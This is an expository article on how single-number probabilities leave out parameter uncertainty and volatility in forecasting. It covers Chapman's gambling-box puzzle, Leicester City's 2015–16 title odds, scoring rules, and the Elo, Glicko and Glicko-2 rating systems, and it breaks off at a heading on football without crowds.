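# Volatility and the limits of single-number probabilities in forecasting sport and other repeated events

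## What one probability says, and what it leaves out

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome is not yet known. Bookmakers, rating systems, weather services and newspapers publish such forecasts every day, most of them as a single figure, such as a 65% chance that the home team will win. A single figure given without a statement of its uncertainty is called a point probability. It averages over everything the forecaster considers possible and, like any average, does not show the spread of the values behind it.

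Sport is convenient for studying what a single probability leaves out, because the same kind of event recurs often, people keep full records, and betting markets price nearly every result. A bare 65% leaves out outcome variance, the scatter of results that remains even for someone who knows the probability exactly. A team that truly wins 65% of its matches can win five out of ten in one stretch and nine out of ten in another. It also leaves out parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the 65% itself, since the forecaster estimated it from limited data and it might really be 58% or 71%. A third omission is possible regime change, a lasting shift in the conditions behind the results, such as a new manager or a new rule, that makes older data misleading. Volatility, a word often used loosely for all of these, here means how fast a quantity changes over time, whether that quantity is a team's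 strength, the margin in a game or the forecast itself.

For many purposes the omission is harmless. A small gambling puzzle shows where it stops being so.

### Boxes that agree on the first coin

David Chapman posed this puzzle in *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability*, a 2013 article on the discussion site LessWrong. A gambler gets a hundred one-dollar coins and a sealed box with a slot. Each coin put in the slot spins a wheel with a hundred holes around its rim, some open and the rest plugged. The box returns two dollars if the wheel stops at an open hole and nothing otherwise.

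The brown box has 45 open holes, so it pays with probability 0.45. There are also two green boxes that look identical from the outside. One has 90 open holes and pays nine times in ten, and the other has none and never pays. A gambler who picks a green box at random also has a 0.45 chance of winning on the first coin, so the expected return on that coin is 90 cents for either colour.

With the brown box, the gambler should keep all hundred coins. With a green one, he should risk a coin or two, because only the good machine can pay out. After one payout he should play every remaining coin, each with an expected return of $1.80. Chapman left the stopping rule as an exercise and later agreed with a reader who answered "stop after two losses". Suppose the gambler never replays his winnings, quits if his first *k* coins all lose, and otherwise plays the whole hundred. He ends with an average of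 $135.54 for *k* = 1, $138.61 for *k* = 2 and $138.46 for *k* = 3, compared with $100 if he doesn't play.

The two colours differ in how likely they are to pay out on two coins in a row. The probability is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 for the brown box and ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, twice as much, for a green box. Chapman's article also has a blue box, whose payout probability he fixed at random somewhere between 0 and 0.9. Its probability of two payouts in a row is between the other two.

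| Box | First coin pays | First two coins pay | Chance for the second coin after a payout | Chance for the second coin after a failure | Standard deviation of payouts in 100 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Blue | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 26 |
| Green | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 45 |

### When the average is enough

Let θ be the unknown probability and E[θ] its mean. A bettor stakes one unit at odds that return *d* units if the event happens. For any particular θ his expected profit is θ*d* − 1, and averaging over his uncertainty about θ gives E[θ]*d* − 1, which depends on the mean of θ but not on its spread. The risk of the bet doesn't depend on the spread either, because a yes-or-no bet has only two results and E[θ] determines the chance of each.

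The same holds for a one-off decision outside gambling. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) describes a couple who must book a wedding venue months ahead, either outdoors or indoors. Suppose the outdoor venue is worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, and the indoor one is worth 6 and 8. The two choices break even at a one-in-three chance of rain. A couple who put the chance of rain at 30% should book outdoors, whether the 30% comes from a century of records or from a guess. Their doubt about the figure affects only how much a better forecast would be worth to them. If the true chance is 40%, the outdoor booking is worth 0.8 less on average than the indoor one; if it is 20%, the outdoor booking is still the better choice.

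So the mean suffices for one event, on terms already set, with nothing to learn for next time. (How much to stake is a separate question once the same doubtful estimate feeds a long run of bets.) Now take *n* events that share one unknown θ and are independent of each other given θ. Let *S* be the number of successes. Its variance is

Var(*S*) = *n* · E[θ(1 − θ)] + *n*² · Var(θ).

The first term is outcome variance, averaged over the values θ might have. The second is parameter uncertainty. An error in θ shifts the expected result of every coin in the same direction, so the expected count is off by *n* times the error, and squaring turns the *n* into *n*². For *n* = 1 the two terms always add up to E[θ](1 − E[θ]), however the forecaster's doubt is divided between them, so a single coin cannot distinguish the boxes. For a hundred coins, the brown box has a variance of 24.75, all from the first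 term. The green box has 4.5 from the first term and 2,025 from the second.

Sporting estimates are less extreme. Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance in every game, and his uncertainty about that figure has a standard deviation of five percentage points. This uncertainty contributes about 15% of the variance in the number of wins over a 17-game American football season, and 62% over a 162-game baseball season. Its share grows because luck averages out over more games, while an error shared by every game does not.

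### Exchangeability and Jaynes's distribution

In the boxes, θ is a count of holes. A football team has no holes to count, so it is unclear what its "unknown true probability" of winning could be. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave an answer that doesn't require anything to count. A series of events is exchangeable for a person if the probability they give to any pattern of results depends only on the number of successes and not on their order, so that win-win-loss is exactly as likely as loss-win-win. De Finetti proved that anyone who considers an endless series exchangeable gives the same probabilities as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown θ, spreads their belief over its possible values, and treats the results as independent given θ. The θ in the variance formula can therefore simply mean the long-run share of successes, and the uncertainty about θ can be understood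 as a pattern in a person's expectations about results.

De Finetti went further and held that chance is objectified credence, or degree of belief projected onto the world. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds this hard to understand because it seems to assume a symmetry in rational belief that he thinks should not be there. In sport the symmetry is plainly an approximation. Few followers of a team would make the same forecast for its next match after five defeats and then five wins as after five wins and then five defeats, though the number of wins is the same. A forecaster who pools ten results as exchangeable assumes that no regime change took place among them.

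The physicist E. T. Jaynes reached a similar construction by a different route. In an example Chapman quotes, Jaynes looks carefully at an honest penny and gives heads a probability of 1/2. After reading what he can about Mars, he also gives 1/2 to the proposition that there was once life there, yet his "internal" state of knowledge about the two is very different. He represented this difference with what he called the A_p distribution. For a proposition A, A_p stands for a state of evidence that would put the probability of A at exactly *p*, and the distribution spreads belief over the possible values of *p*. A commenter on *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties* (2015) explains that the ordinary probability of A is then the mean of this distribution. The distribution is a narrow peak at 0.5 for the penny and two spikes, at 0 and 0.9, for the first coin in a green box.

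A forecaster who regards matches as exchangeable has much less to store. Thirty-eight matches, each won or not won, have about 275 billion possible sequences, and in principle he could store a probability for each. He can instead store one curve over θ and update it after each result, without remembering the colour of the box or the order of the matches. Some chess rating systems store a compact version of such a curve, in the form of a rating with an uncertainty attached.

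### Leicester City's 81 points

A football season shows how much the second term of the formula can change a forecast while leaving its average the same. A modest club in England's Premier League might have, in each of its 38 matches, a 0.30 chance of a win, 0.27 of a draw and 0.43 of a defeat. A win earns three points and a draw one. The mean per match is 1.17 points and the variance 1.60, so the club's expected season total is 44.5 points, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

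Leicester City, fourteenth the year before, won the league in 2015–16 with 81 points. For the imaginary club that total lies 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the normal approximation puts the chance of reaching it at about 1 in 700,000. (The bell curve is a rough tool so far out. An exact calculation with the same three probabilities gives something near 1 in 270,000.)

All of that spread is outcome variance, because the calculation treats 0.30, 0.27 and 0.43 as known, though nobody knows these probabilities in August. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about the club's strength has a standard deviation of 10 points over the season, or about a quarter of a point per match. Adding the variance from luck (61) to the variance from this uncertainty (100) gives 161, for a standard deviation of 12.7. The mean is still 44.5 points, but 81 is now only 2.9 standard deviations away, and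 the chance of reaching it is about 1 in 500. The 10 points is an assumption, and the result depends on it. With 5 points instead, the chance is about 1 in 25,000. Two forecasters could publish the same win, draw and loss probabilities for every match, yet their estimates of the chance of reaching 81 points could differ by a factor of a thousand.

The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* warns about such figures in general. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, most of the real probability of an upset comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The football figures show the same effect. If a forecaster is 99% sure of the fixed-strength model and gives the other 1% to the version with 10 points of doubt, his overall probability of 81 points is about 1 in 47,000, and over nine-tenths of that comes from the second model.

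British bookmakers had offered odds of 5,000 to 1 against Leicester winning the title, meaning a profit of £5,000 on a £1 stake. Decimal odds give the total return per unit staked, including the stake, so 5,000 to 1 becomes 5,001. The implied probability is one divided by the decimal odds, here 0.02%. This is about 140 times the probability from the first calculation and a tenth of that from the second.

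Implied probabilities are usually a little too high because the bookmaker builds in a margin. For the single match above, he might offer odds of 3.15 on the win, 3.50 on the draw and 2.20 on the defeat. The implied probabilities are 0.317, 0.286 and 0.455, which add up to 1.058. The excess of 5.8% is called the overround. Dividing each probability by 1.058 recovers 0.30, 0.27 and 0.43, but this assumes the bookmaker spread his margin proportionally. He often takes a larger margin on outsiders. Aldous and Bruss, for example, mention the low returns that racetrack bettors get from longshots.

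The bookmaker's margin should also reflect the uncertainty in his own estimate. Aldous and Bruss consider a monopolist whose customers' beliefs are spread evenly from *L* below the true probability to *L* above it. If he knows that probability, his best two prices are *L*/3 above and below it. If his estimate has a standard error of σ (the typical size of its chance error), the best distance grows to (*L*/3)(2 − √(1 − 9σ²/*L*²)). With *L* at 15 percentage points and σ at 3, the distance rises from 5 points to 6, and the overround from 10% to 12%. A bettor who faces fixed odds on one event can ignore the spread of his estimate, but the bookmaker has to allow for it because his customers choose which side of his error to bet on.

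Leicester's single title is weak evidence about whether odds of 5,000 to 1 were a blunder. Someone who had thought 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,001 equally plausible should now favour 1 in 500 by ten to one, but someone who had favoured the bookmakers' 1 in 5,001 by 99 to 1 should still favour it by about ten to one. People also discuss Leicester's odds because Leicester won, and rarely revisit the odds on outsiders who finished tenth, so a fair test would need the record of all such odds over thousands of club-seasons. Winning the title is also a different event from earning 81 points. Arsenal came second with 71, so Leicester could have won with considerably fewer points, while in other years 81 would not have been enough.

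The season is still some evidence of Leicester's strength. Under the model with 10 points of doubt, the best estimate after the season attributes 23 of the 36.5 surplus points to the team being better than previously thought and the rest to luck, so the model predicts about 67 points in a repeat season. Leicester took 44 in 2016–17. If its strength had stayed constant, the model would give a total that low only about a 1 in 100 chance. One pair of seasons is weak evidence, but it suggests that Leicester's strength changed between them. A model with a fixed θ can't describe such a change, however wide the distribution for θ.

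### The dispute over whether one number suffices

Chapman took his boxes to show that "a single probability value fails to capture everything you know" about an uncertain event. Readers objected at length, and one of them, Jeremy Salwen, reduced the green-box problem to two coins and listed every possible plan. Keeping both coins leaves $2, while putting both in gives $1.80 on average. Putting one in and risking the second only if the first pays out gives an average of $2.26, compared with $1.44 for risking the second only if the first doesn't pay out. The best plan can be found by comparing ordinary expected values, without any probabilities of probabilities. In Salwen's view, a gambler who refuses to put in a first coin has miscalculated by leaving out the value of what he would learn from it.

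Salwen added a parable about a disorganised shop where every working day has a one-in-five chance of being payday. A worker who earns $100 a day reckons that going in today is worth $20, stays at home, and repeats the calculation every morning. His mistake is to ignore future consequences, and giving him a curve sharply peaked at 0.2 would not correct it. Another commenter changed the parable so that one employer in five pays every day and the other four never pay. The chance of being paid on the first day is still one in five, but a worker who goes home unpaid should not come back. To tell the two situations apart, he needs to keep track of more than the 0.2 probability.

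Another commenter, whom Chapman answered in several rounds, argued that the probabilities of sequences supply the missing information. The argument uses Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has occurred *m* times in succession will occur again with probability (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). If someone knows that one coin is fair and applies Laplace's rule to another, each flip of either coin, taken by itself, has probability 0.5 of heads. But ten heads in a row have probability 1/1,024 for the fair coin and 1/11 for the other. The commenter argued that expressing this difference requires no second kind of probability, because how easily an estimate moves can be derived from the ordinary probabilities of whole sequences.

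In a related objection, *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties* argues that a true-or-false proposition has only one parameter, *p*, so *p* must express everything about one's certainty. New evidence then changes *p* only through the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence is more probable if the proposition is true than if it is false. This updating rule is correct, but the likelihood ratio depends on information that *p* leaves out. Suppose the proposition is "the second coin will pay" and the evidence is that the first one did. For the brown box the ratio is 1, so the estimate stays at 0.45. For the green box the ratio is 11, so the estimate rises to 0.9. Both estimates start at 0.45, so that number alone is not enough to work out either ratio.

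The two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics. When the order of results does not matter, de Finetti's theorem shows that the curve over θ and the table of sequence probabilities express the same beliefs. Salwen is right that probability theory needs no new ingredient, and Chapman granted that decision theory handles the boxes well and that meta-probability was "a solution" among others. He wondered whether "simple" would have been a better word than "single". But the probabilities that forecasters publish are nearly always of the simple kind. A reader who sees a 65% chance of a win on Saturday and 65% again for the Saturday after cannot work out the chance of two wins from those figures. That chance is 42% if the forecaster is sure of the 65% figure, and higher if he is not.

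### Uncertainty that fits no distribution

Both camps assume that the forecaster can write down some distribution. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that business decisions often rest on uncertainty that nobody can measure, and he kept the word "risk" for the kind that people can. In his second article, *Probability and radical uncertainty* (2013), Chapman moves his box examples closer to Knight's unmeasurable kind. He hands the gambler a black box carved with runes and says only that it is interesting. A flat curve from 0 to 1 would treat it like the blue box, but the gambler knows that the blue box's curve is flat because Chapman told him how he set it. He has no such information about the black box. He could add a curve over the possible curves, and then another over those. Extra layers like these change little for the blue box. If the gambler gives Chapman an 80% chance of honesty,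 and assumes the box never pays if Chapman lied, his estimate drops from 0.45 to 0.36 and he quits a little earlier. But the black box might play music or jump into the gambler's lap, so the chance of two dollars is not obviously the right thing to estimate.

Some of his readers wanted to keep probabilities even there. They proposed adding a "none of the above" category and basing its probability on how often past lists of possibilities had turned out to be incomplete. This works for someone with a record of past surprises. The philosopher John D. Norton is stricter. He holds that precise probabilities are legitimate only where the facts of the case are precise enough to support them; otherwise the result may be an artefact of the method. Most sporting forecasts meet this standard fairly well, because forecasters can draw on thousands of earlier matches played under the same rules. They meet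 it less well after an unprecedented regime change, when the forecaster has to judge which of those matches are still relevant.

*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) recommends that forecasters with little faith in a number still state it precisely, and add how easily it would change. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should say so, and could add that its standard error is about 0.1, or that an hour's thought might shift it up or down by a factor of two. Vaguer statements such as "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", which many people use when they are unsure, throw information away.

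The post *Estimate Stability* makes the same distinction between a 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads, which no likely news will change, and a 50% chance that a friend comes to a party, which one message could settle. Its author suggests measuring stability by simulating the evidence that might arrive and seeing how widely the resulting estimates vary. For the boxes, this spread can be calculated exactly. After one coin, the estimate for the next has a standard deviation of 0.41 in a green box, 0.14 in the blue one and zero in the brown. The figure depends on which evidence is considered, here a single coin, so a forecaster who reports it should name that evidence.

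### Calibration and scores

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure they use. Aldous and Bruss note that a forecaster can approach this by keeping records. If only 15% of the events he put at 20% happen, he can say 15% the next time his method produces 20%. But calibration alone is a weak test. Over a long series of freshly drawn green boxes with one coin in each, a forecaster who says 0.45 every time is calibrated, and so is one who looks inside each box and says 0.9 or 0.

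The Brier score distinguishes them. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over events, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 65% forecast scores 0.35² = 0.1225 if the team wins and 0.65² = 0.4225 if it does not. When a match can end in a win, draw or loss, the score adds the squared differences for all three. Aldous and Bruss show that if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². No forecaster can reduce the first term. The second is the squared error of the forecast, so in the long run differences between forecasters' scores show who was closer to the true probabilities, even though nobody observes those probabilities. In the series of green boxes, the forecaster who looked inside averages 0.045 and the other averages 0.2475.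 The difference, 0.2025, equals Var(θ), the parameter uncertainty in the variance formula.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the 65% forecast scores 0.43 after a win and 1.05 after any other result. Log loss punishes a near-certain forecast that turns out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gave the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion and saw him lose would get a Brier score of almost 1, the worst possible, but a log loss of 20.7, enough to outweigh years of good forecasts. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster expects his best score when he reports what he believes. Someone who believes 65% expects a Brier score of 0.2275 if he reports 65%, and 0.2375 if he exaggerates to 75%.

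Neither score, when applied to one event at a time, rewards a forecaster for knowing how firm his probability is. Weather services often publish a whole range of outcomes and need scores made for ranges. For yes-or-no events, it is enough to ask forecasters about more than one event at once. If one forecaster mistakes a green box for a brown one and another understands it, both give the first coin a 0.45 chance of paying, so they score the same. For the chance that the first two coins both pay, the mistaken forecaster says 0.2025 and has an expected Brier score of 0.282. The other says 0.405 and has a better expected score, 0.241.

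## Chess ratings that carry their own uncertainty

A chess forecaster has to work out how uncertain he is from game results, unlike the gambler with a green box, who knew because Chapman had told him how the boxes worked. Some players compete every weekend and others once in five years, and they improve or decline between games. Statisticians have used chess organisations' records of millions of games to build ratings that include this uncertainty and to test whether including it improves forecasts.

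### Elo's single number

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that most of the chess world still uses. Each player has one number, which might be 1,400 for a modest club player and 2,800 for a world champion. If players A and B have ratings *r*_A and *r*_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. It is 0.50 for equal ratings, 0.76 for a 200-point advantage and 0.91 for a 400-point advantage. After the game, each player's rating *r* moves in proportion to the surprise:

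*r*′ = *r* + *K*(*s* − E),

where *s* is the actual score and *K* sets the size of the step. With *K* = 32, a player rated 1700 who beats another 1700 gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Had the winner started 200 points ahead, he would have gained only 8.

In an example from the statistician Mark Glickman, reproduced in the blog post *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, the first of these 1700 players has just returned to tournaments after many years, while the second plays every weekend. If the first player wins, Elo's formula still moves 16 points from the second to the first. But the returning player's old rating is a poor guide to his present strength, so the win should raise it a lot. The regular's rating should hardly change, because it is based on plenty of recent games and he lost to someone whose strength is unknown. Elo treats all ratings as equally precise, which Glickman (2000)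 called its "fundamental weakness" in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*.

### Glicko's second number

Glickman's own system, Glicko, dates from the mid-1990s and gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, or RD. The RD is the standard deviation of the forecaster's belief about the player's strength. If a player has a rating of 1850 and an RD of 50, there is a 95% chance that their true strength is between about 1750 and 1950. Together, the two numbers summarize a curve like the one over θ in the previous section, but over strength instead of probability.

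The calculation runs in rating periods, often a month each. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, a description of a later variant, sets out the formulas. The first step widens the RD for the time that has passed:

RD_new = √(RD² + *c*²), up to a maximum of 350.

The constant *c* is the typical change in a player's strength over one period. Suppose a regular player has an RD of 50, a newcomer has an RD of 350, and an administrator thinks the regular player's rating would become as uncertain as the newcomer's after 100 months without a game. Then *c*² = (350² − 50²)/100 = 1,200, so *c* is about 35 points. The regular player's RD would be 130 after one idle year and 177 after two.

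The second step discounts games against opponents whose strength is uncertain. The discount factor is

g(RD) = 1 / √(1 + 3*q*²RD²/π²), with *q* = ln(10)/400 ≈ 0.00576.

Glicko multiplies the rating difference in Elo's formula by a factor, g, which shrinks as the opponent's rating deviation (RD) grows. This pulls the expected score towards one half. The factor is 0.99 for an RD of 50, 0.84 for 200 and 0.67 for 350.

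The third step is the update itself. For games *j* = 1, 2, … in the period, with scores *s*_j and expected scores E_j,

1/*d*² = *q*² Σ g(RD_j)² E_j(1 − E_j),

RD′² = 1 / (1/RD² + 1/*d*²),

*r*′ = *r* + *q* RD′² Σ g(RD_j)(*s*_j − E_j).

Here *d* is the standard error of an estimate of the player's strength based on these games alone. The middle line combines that information with what the forecaster already knew, so the RD always shrinks when someone plays.

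In the example of the two 1700 players, the returning player might have an RD of 350 and the regular player an RD of 50. Both have an expected score of 0.5. After the returning player wins, his rating rises 175 points to 1875 and his RD falls to 248. The regular player's rating drops 5 points to 1695, and his RD stays at almost exactly 50. Elo would produce the same rating changes with a *K* of 350 for the returning player and less than 10 for the regular player.

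When forecasting a game rather than updating ratings after one, Glickman includes both players' uncertainty in the factor, which becomes g(√(RD_A² + RD_B²)). A 200-point advantage gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.76 under Elo. Under Glicko, the expected score is 0.755 if both players have an RD of 50, 0.74 if both have 100, 0.70 for 200, and 0.65 for 350.

Uncertainty about the players' strength changes the point probability, because the curve that turns rating differences into probabilities flattens out at the top. Suppose the true difference is equally likely to be 0 or 400 points. Those differences give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.91, which average 0.70, while the average difference of 200 points gives 0.76. A forecaster who ignores the uncertainty will therefore be overconfident about favourites. This is consistent with the earlier result that a bet on one event depends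 only on the mean of θ and not on its spread, because spread in the rating difference changes the mean of θ.

Favourites in real games score less than Elo predicts. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, published on the chess site ChessBase, counts 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 between players rated in the 1900s and players rated in the 1400s. Elo's table gives the stronger players an expected score of 92%, but they scored 86.6%. Uncertain ratings can explain only part of the shortfall. For a gap of about 500 points, Glicko would predict 86.6% only if both players had an RD of around 260, which is close to a newcomer's. Some of the shortfall probably comes from improving players whose ratings lag behind their strength.

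### Volatility in Glicko-2

Glicko uses the same *c* for everyone, which treats a fifteen-year-old's strength as changing at the same pace as a fifty-year-old's. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, pointed out that models with such a fixed variance don't allow for sudden changes in strength. He let the variance change over time, as some models of financial prices do, and applied the model to American football and chess.

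Glicko-2, the practical version, replaces *c* with a separate volatility σ for each player, which measures how erratic his strength is from one period to the next. A new player starts at σ = 0.06 in the system's internal units of 173.7 rating points, or about 10 points per period. At the end of a period, the program compares how far the player's results differed from the prediction with the difference that would be expected given his RD, his volatility and the luck in the games. σ goes up if the actual difference was larger and down if it was smaller. A constant τ, usually between 0.3 and 1.2, limits how far σ can move. The program then widens the RD using the new σ and updates the rating much as Glicko does.

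One surprising month changes a player's volatility very little. Suppose a player with a rating of 1700, an RD of 50 and the starting volatility plays ten equally rated regulars and scores nine points instead of the expected five. Without draws, luck alone would produce a score that high about once in a hundred months. With τ at 0.5, his volatility rises from 10.42 to 10.44 points per period, and his RD still falls from 50 to 46. Glickman wrote in 2000 that a series of inconsistent results raises the uncertainty. The formula does work in that direction, but at ordinary settings it takes a very long series.

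Glicko-Boost, which Glickman entered in a chess forecasting competition, reacts faster. If a player's monthly score beats expectation by more than 1.96 standard deviations, the program increases the RD he had at the start of the month and rates the games again. An equally surprising low score doesn't increase the RD. In Glickman's made-up tournament, a player with a rating of 2075 and an RD of 120 scores 5½ out of 6 against opponents rated about 200 points higher. His RD is raised to 153 before the second calculation, and his final rating is 2330 instead of 2265.

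A player's volatility also depends on how a site groups games for rating. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* objects that Lichess, a free chess server, rates games one at a time instead of in batches, so its volatilities don't rise and fall as Glickman intended.

### Team strength that drifts

Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) point out in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* that chess ratings and models of team strength have the same structure. In a state-space model, each competitor has a hidden strength that changes over time, and the forecaster sees only results that depend on it. The forecaster keeps a distribution over each strength, widens it for the time since the last match, and then corrects it with the new result. Glicko approximates the widening and the correction using one rating and one RD per player.

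Before he published Glicko, Glickman worked with Hal Stern on a model of National Football League (NFL) scores, published in 1998. The expected points margin is the home team's strength minus the visitors' strength, plus an advantage specific to that home ground. Actual margins follow a bell curve around this figure. Each week, a team's strength moves slightly towards the league average and also changes at random. The same happens between seasons, but with different settings because players leave and others arrive. The model therefore treats luck in individual games separately from changes in team strength.

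In English football, Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles took a simpler route in 1997. They modelled the goals each side scores and gave older matches less weight when estimating each team's attack and defence, without explicitly modelling how strength changes. A match played *t* half-weeks ago counts exp(−0.0065*t*) as much as one played today, which is about half after one year and a quarter after two. They chose 0.0065 because it gave the best predictions of results.

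Such weighting limits how far parameter uncertainty can fall. If a club plays 38 league matches a year and each match loses half its weight every year, even an endless record holds only as much information as about 110 equally weighted matches. A win rate estimated from it has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, and adding older results won't reduce it. Discounting old matches more slowly would, but the estimate would then depend more on how good the team used to be.

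In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) estimated how fast teams change in the four big North American leagues: the NFL, the National Basketball Association (NBA), the National Hockey League (NHL) and Major League Baseball (MLB). They used about ten seasons of betting odds instead of results, because the odds contain more information about a game than who won it. After removing the bookmaker's margin, they fitted a model like Glickman and Stern's to the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

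The table converts their estimates into percentage points of winning chance for a team that starts out equal to an average opponent on neutral ground. Every column except the last shows a standard deviation. The drift over a season comes from adding up the weekly changes in their model.

| League | Spread between teams | Change in one week | Drift over a season | Random change between seasons | Strength carried into next season |
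|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 15.9 | 4.1 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 62% |
| NFL | 13.6 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 8.2 | 69% |
| NHL | 6.1 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 54% |
| MLB | 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 62% |

An NFL team that ends one season with a 73% chance of beating an average opponent should start the next at 67%, on average. In every league, the weekly changes in team strength add up to more than the random change between seasons, so a forecast from the opening week can be badly out of date by the final week.

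Some of this drift may not be real. If bettors find out in October that a team was already good in September, its odds shorten although its strength hasn't changed. The weekly estimates therefore mix true volatility with bettors' corrections of earlier errors, and they probably overstate how fast teams change. The distinction matters less to someone forecasting a whole season, since their probabilities will move either way.

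Other forecasters widen their uncertainty on fixed dates. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) adapts Glicko-2 to the Premier League and raises each club's RD and volatility at the start of a season or after a transfer window. This helps when the forecaster knows when a change is coming, but it would not have helped with a sudden shift such as the loss of home crowds in 2020.

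### Seasons simulated with changing ratings

A forecaster can estimate a team's chance of winning a league by simulating the remaining fixtures thousands of times, drawing each result at random from its forecast probabilities. The simplest simulations keep every team's rating fixed throughout. The American news site FiveThirtyEight ran its simulations "hot", updating both teams' ratings after each simulated game and using the new ratings for their next simulated games.

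Hot simulations, which update ratings after each simulated game, give a wider range of final records. If a team has a 50% chance of winning each of 17 games and ratings stay fixed, its number of wins has a standard deviation of 2.06. If the program instead applies Elo's update with *K* = 20, each simulated win adds 10 points to the team's rating and about 1.4 percentage points to its chance of winning the next game, and each loss subtracts the same amounts. The average stays at 8.5 wins, but early wins make later wins more likely, so the standard deviation rises to about 2.55. Under a normal approximation, the chance of 14 or more wins rises from roughly 1 in 130 to 1 in 40.

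The update after a simulated win represents what a forecaster would learn from a real win, even though the simulated win is a random number and can't teach anyone anything about the real team. In seasons where the team wins its first five games, it will more often be a team the forecaster had underrated. The green box shows that the method is sound. One can draw a good or a bad machine and then play two coins, or play the first coin at 0.45, update after a payout, and play the second at 0.90. Both methods give the same 0.405 chance of two payouts.

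With Glicko or a state-space model, a forecaster can draw each team's strength from its estimated distribution at the start of every simulated season, then let it drift. Elo provides no such distribution, so the forecaster has to use hot updating instead, adjusting the ratings after each simulated game. The accuracy of the forecast then depends on *K*. If *K* is too large, the ratings respond too much to chance results and the range of final records is too wide.

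Nguyen and Tran describe a simulation that keeps ratings fixed after simulated games. They ran it from the halfway point of three Premier League seasons, 2013–14 to 2015–16, and compared the simulated points totals with the real ones. The root-mean-square error was 6.5 points. Luck alone would produce an error of about 5.5 points over the last 19 matches, if the variance per match is near the 1.60 of the imaginary club in the Leicester calculation. The rest of the squared error corresponds to an error in team strength of about 3.5 points over the half-season, which a simulation with fixed ratings does not include in its range of points totals. Sixty club-seasons are too few to estimate that figure precisely.

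### How much better than Elo?

*Comparing Predictive Performance Of Chess Ratings With The PlayerRatings Package* (Stephenson, 2012) is the most informative comparison of chess rating systems. It uses about 1.8 million games by 54,205 players between 1999 and 2009. Stephenson rated the players on games up to the end of 2005, tuned each system to predict 2006, and then tested them on held-out games from 2007. His main score is a form of log loss, scaled so that random guessing gets 100 and lower is better.

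On the 2007 games, Elo with a constant *K* of 27 scored 90.13 and Glicko scored 90.02, where lower is better and the guesser scores 100. Glicko's margin over the guesser was 1.11% larger than Elo's, compared with 2.31% larger on the 2006 games used for tuning. Stephenson's extension of Glicko, which also pulls players' ratings towards those of their opponents, improved on Elo by 2.48% in 2007.

Elo can roughly match Glicko's 1.11% gain without a rating deviation. When Stephenson set *K* to 32 for a player's first 30 games and 26 afterwards, Elo scored 90.03. Glicko's gain over the official settings of the world chess federation, FIDE, was larger, at 3.58%, but raising FIDE's *K* by 5 for players with at least 30 games produced a gain of 3.32%. Most of Glicko's advantage there came from larger rating updates, which Elo could also have made. Stephenson notes that methods that weight a player's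 full history by age are often slightly more accurate still, though they need more computation.

Results from other sports are mixed. Duffield and colleagues found that Elo and Glicko tied on tennis, but models that track uncertainty clearly beat Elo on football and chess. Nguyen and Tran improved the Brier score of plain Glicko-2 by 4.04% on Premier League matches, but they didn't compare it with Elo, and most of their gain didn't come from how they handled uncertainty. A home advantage alone improved the score by 2.58%, while extra uncertainty at season breaks and transfer windows improved it by only 0.33%. Betting odds still did better than their best version.

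An RD does little to improve the forecast for a single game between two well-known players. In Stephenson's Glicko ratings for January 2007, Viswanathan Anand was rated 2803 with an RD of 61 and Veselin Topalov 2796 with an RD of 50. With deviations that large, nobody could say which of them was stronger, but the deviations hardly affect a forecast. If two players with these RDs were 100 points apart, the favourite's expected score would be 0.636 under Glicko and 0.640 under Elo.

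Glicko and Elo differ much more when the opponent is a newcomer. When a favourite with an RD of 50 leads an opponent with an RD of 350 by 200 points, Glicko gives 0.68 and Elo 0.76. If Glicko's figures are right and there are no draws, Elo's error adds 0.006 to the expected Brier score in this game, more than 300 times the 0.00002 it adds in the game between elite players. An average over all games in a database therefore depends heavily on how many involve players with few past games. Newly promoted football clubs raise the same difficulty. But storing an RD doesn't guarantee good forecasts for newcomers. *Skill Issues* (2024), a study of ratings in the online shooting game CS:GO, cites an earlier test of Elo, Glicko and Microsoft's TrueSkill, which also stores an uncertainty for each player. In that test, on 100,000 matches of another online game, the systems' predictions got worse when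 new players were added.

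## Football without crowds in 2020

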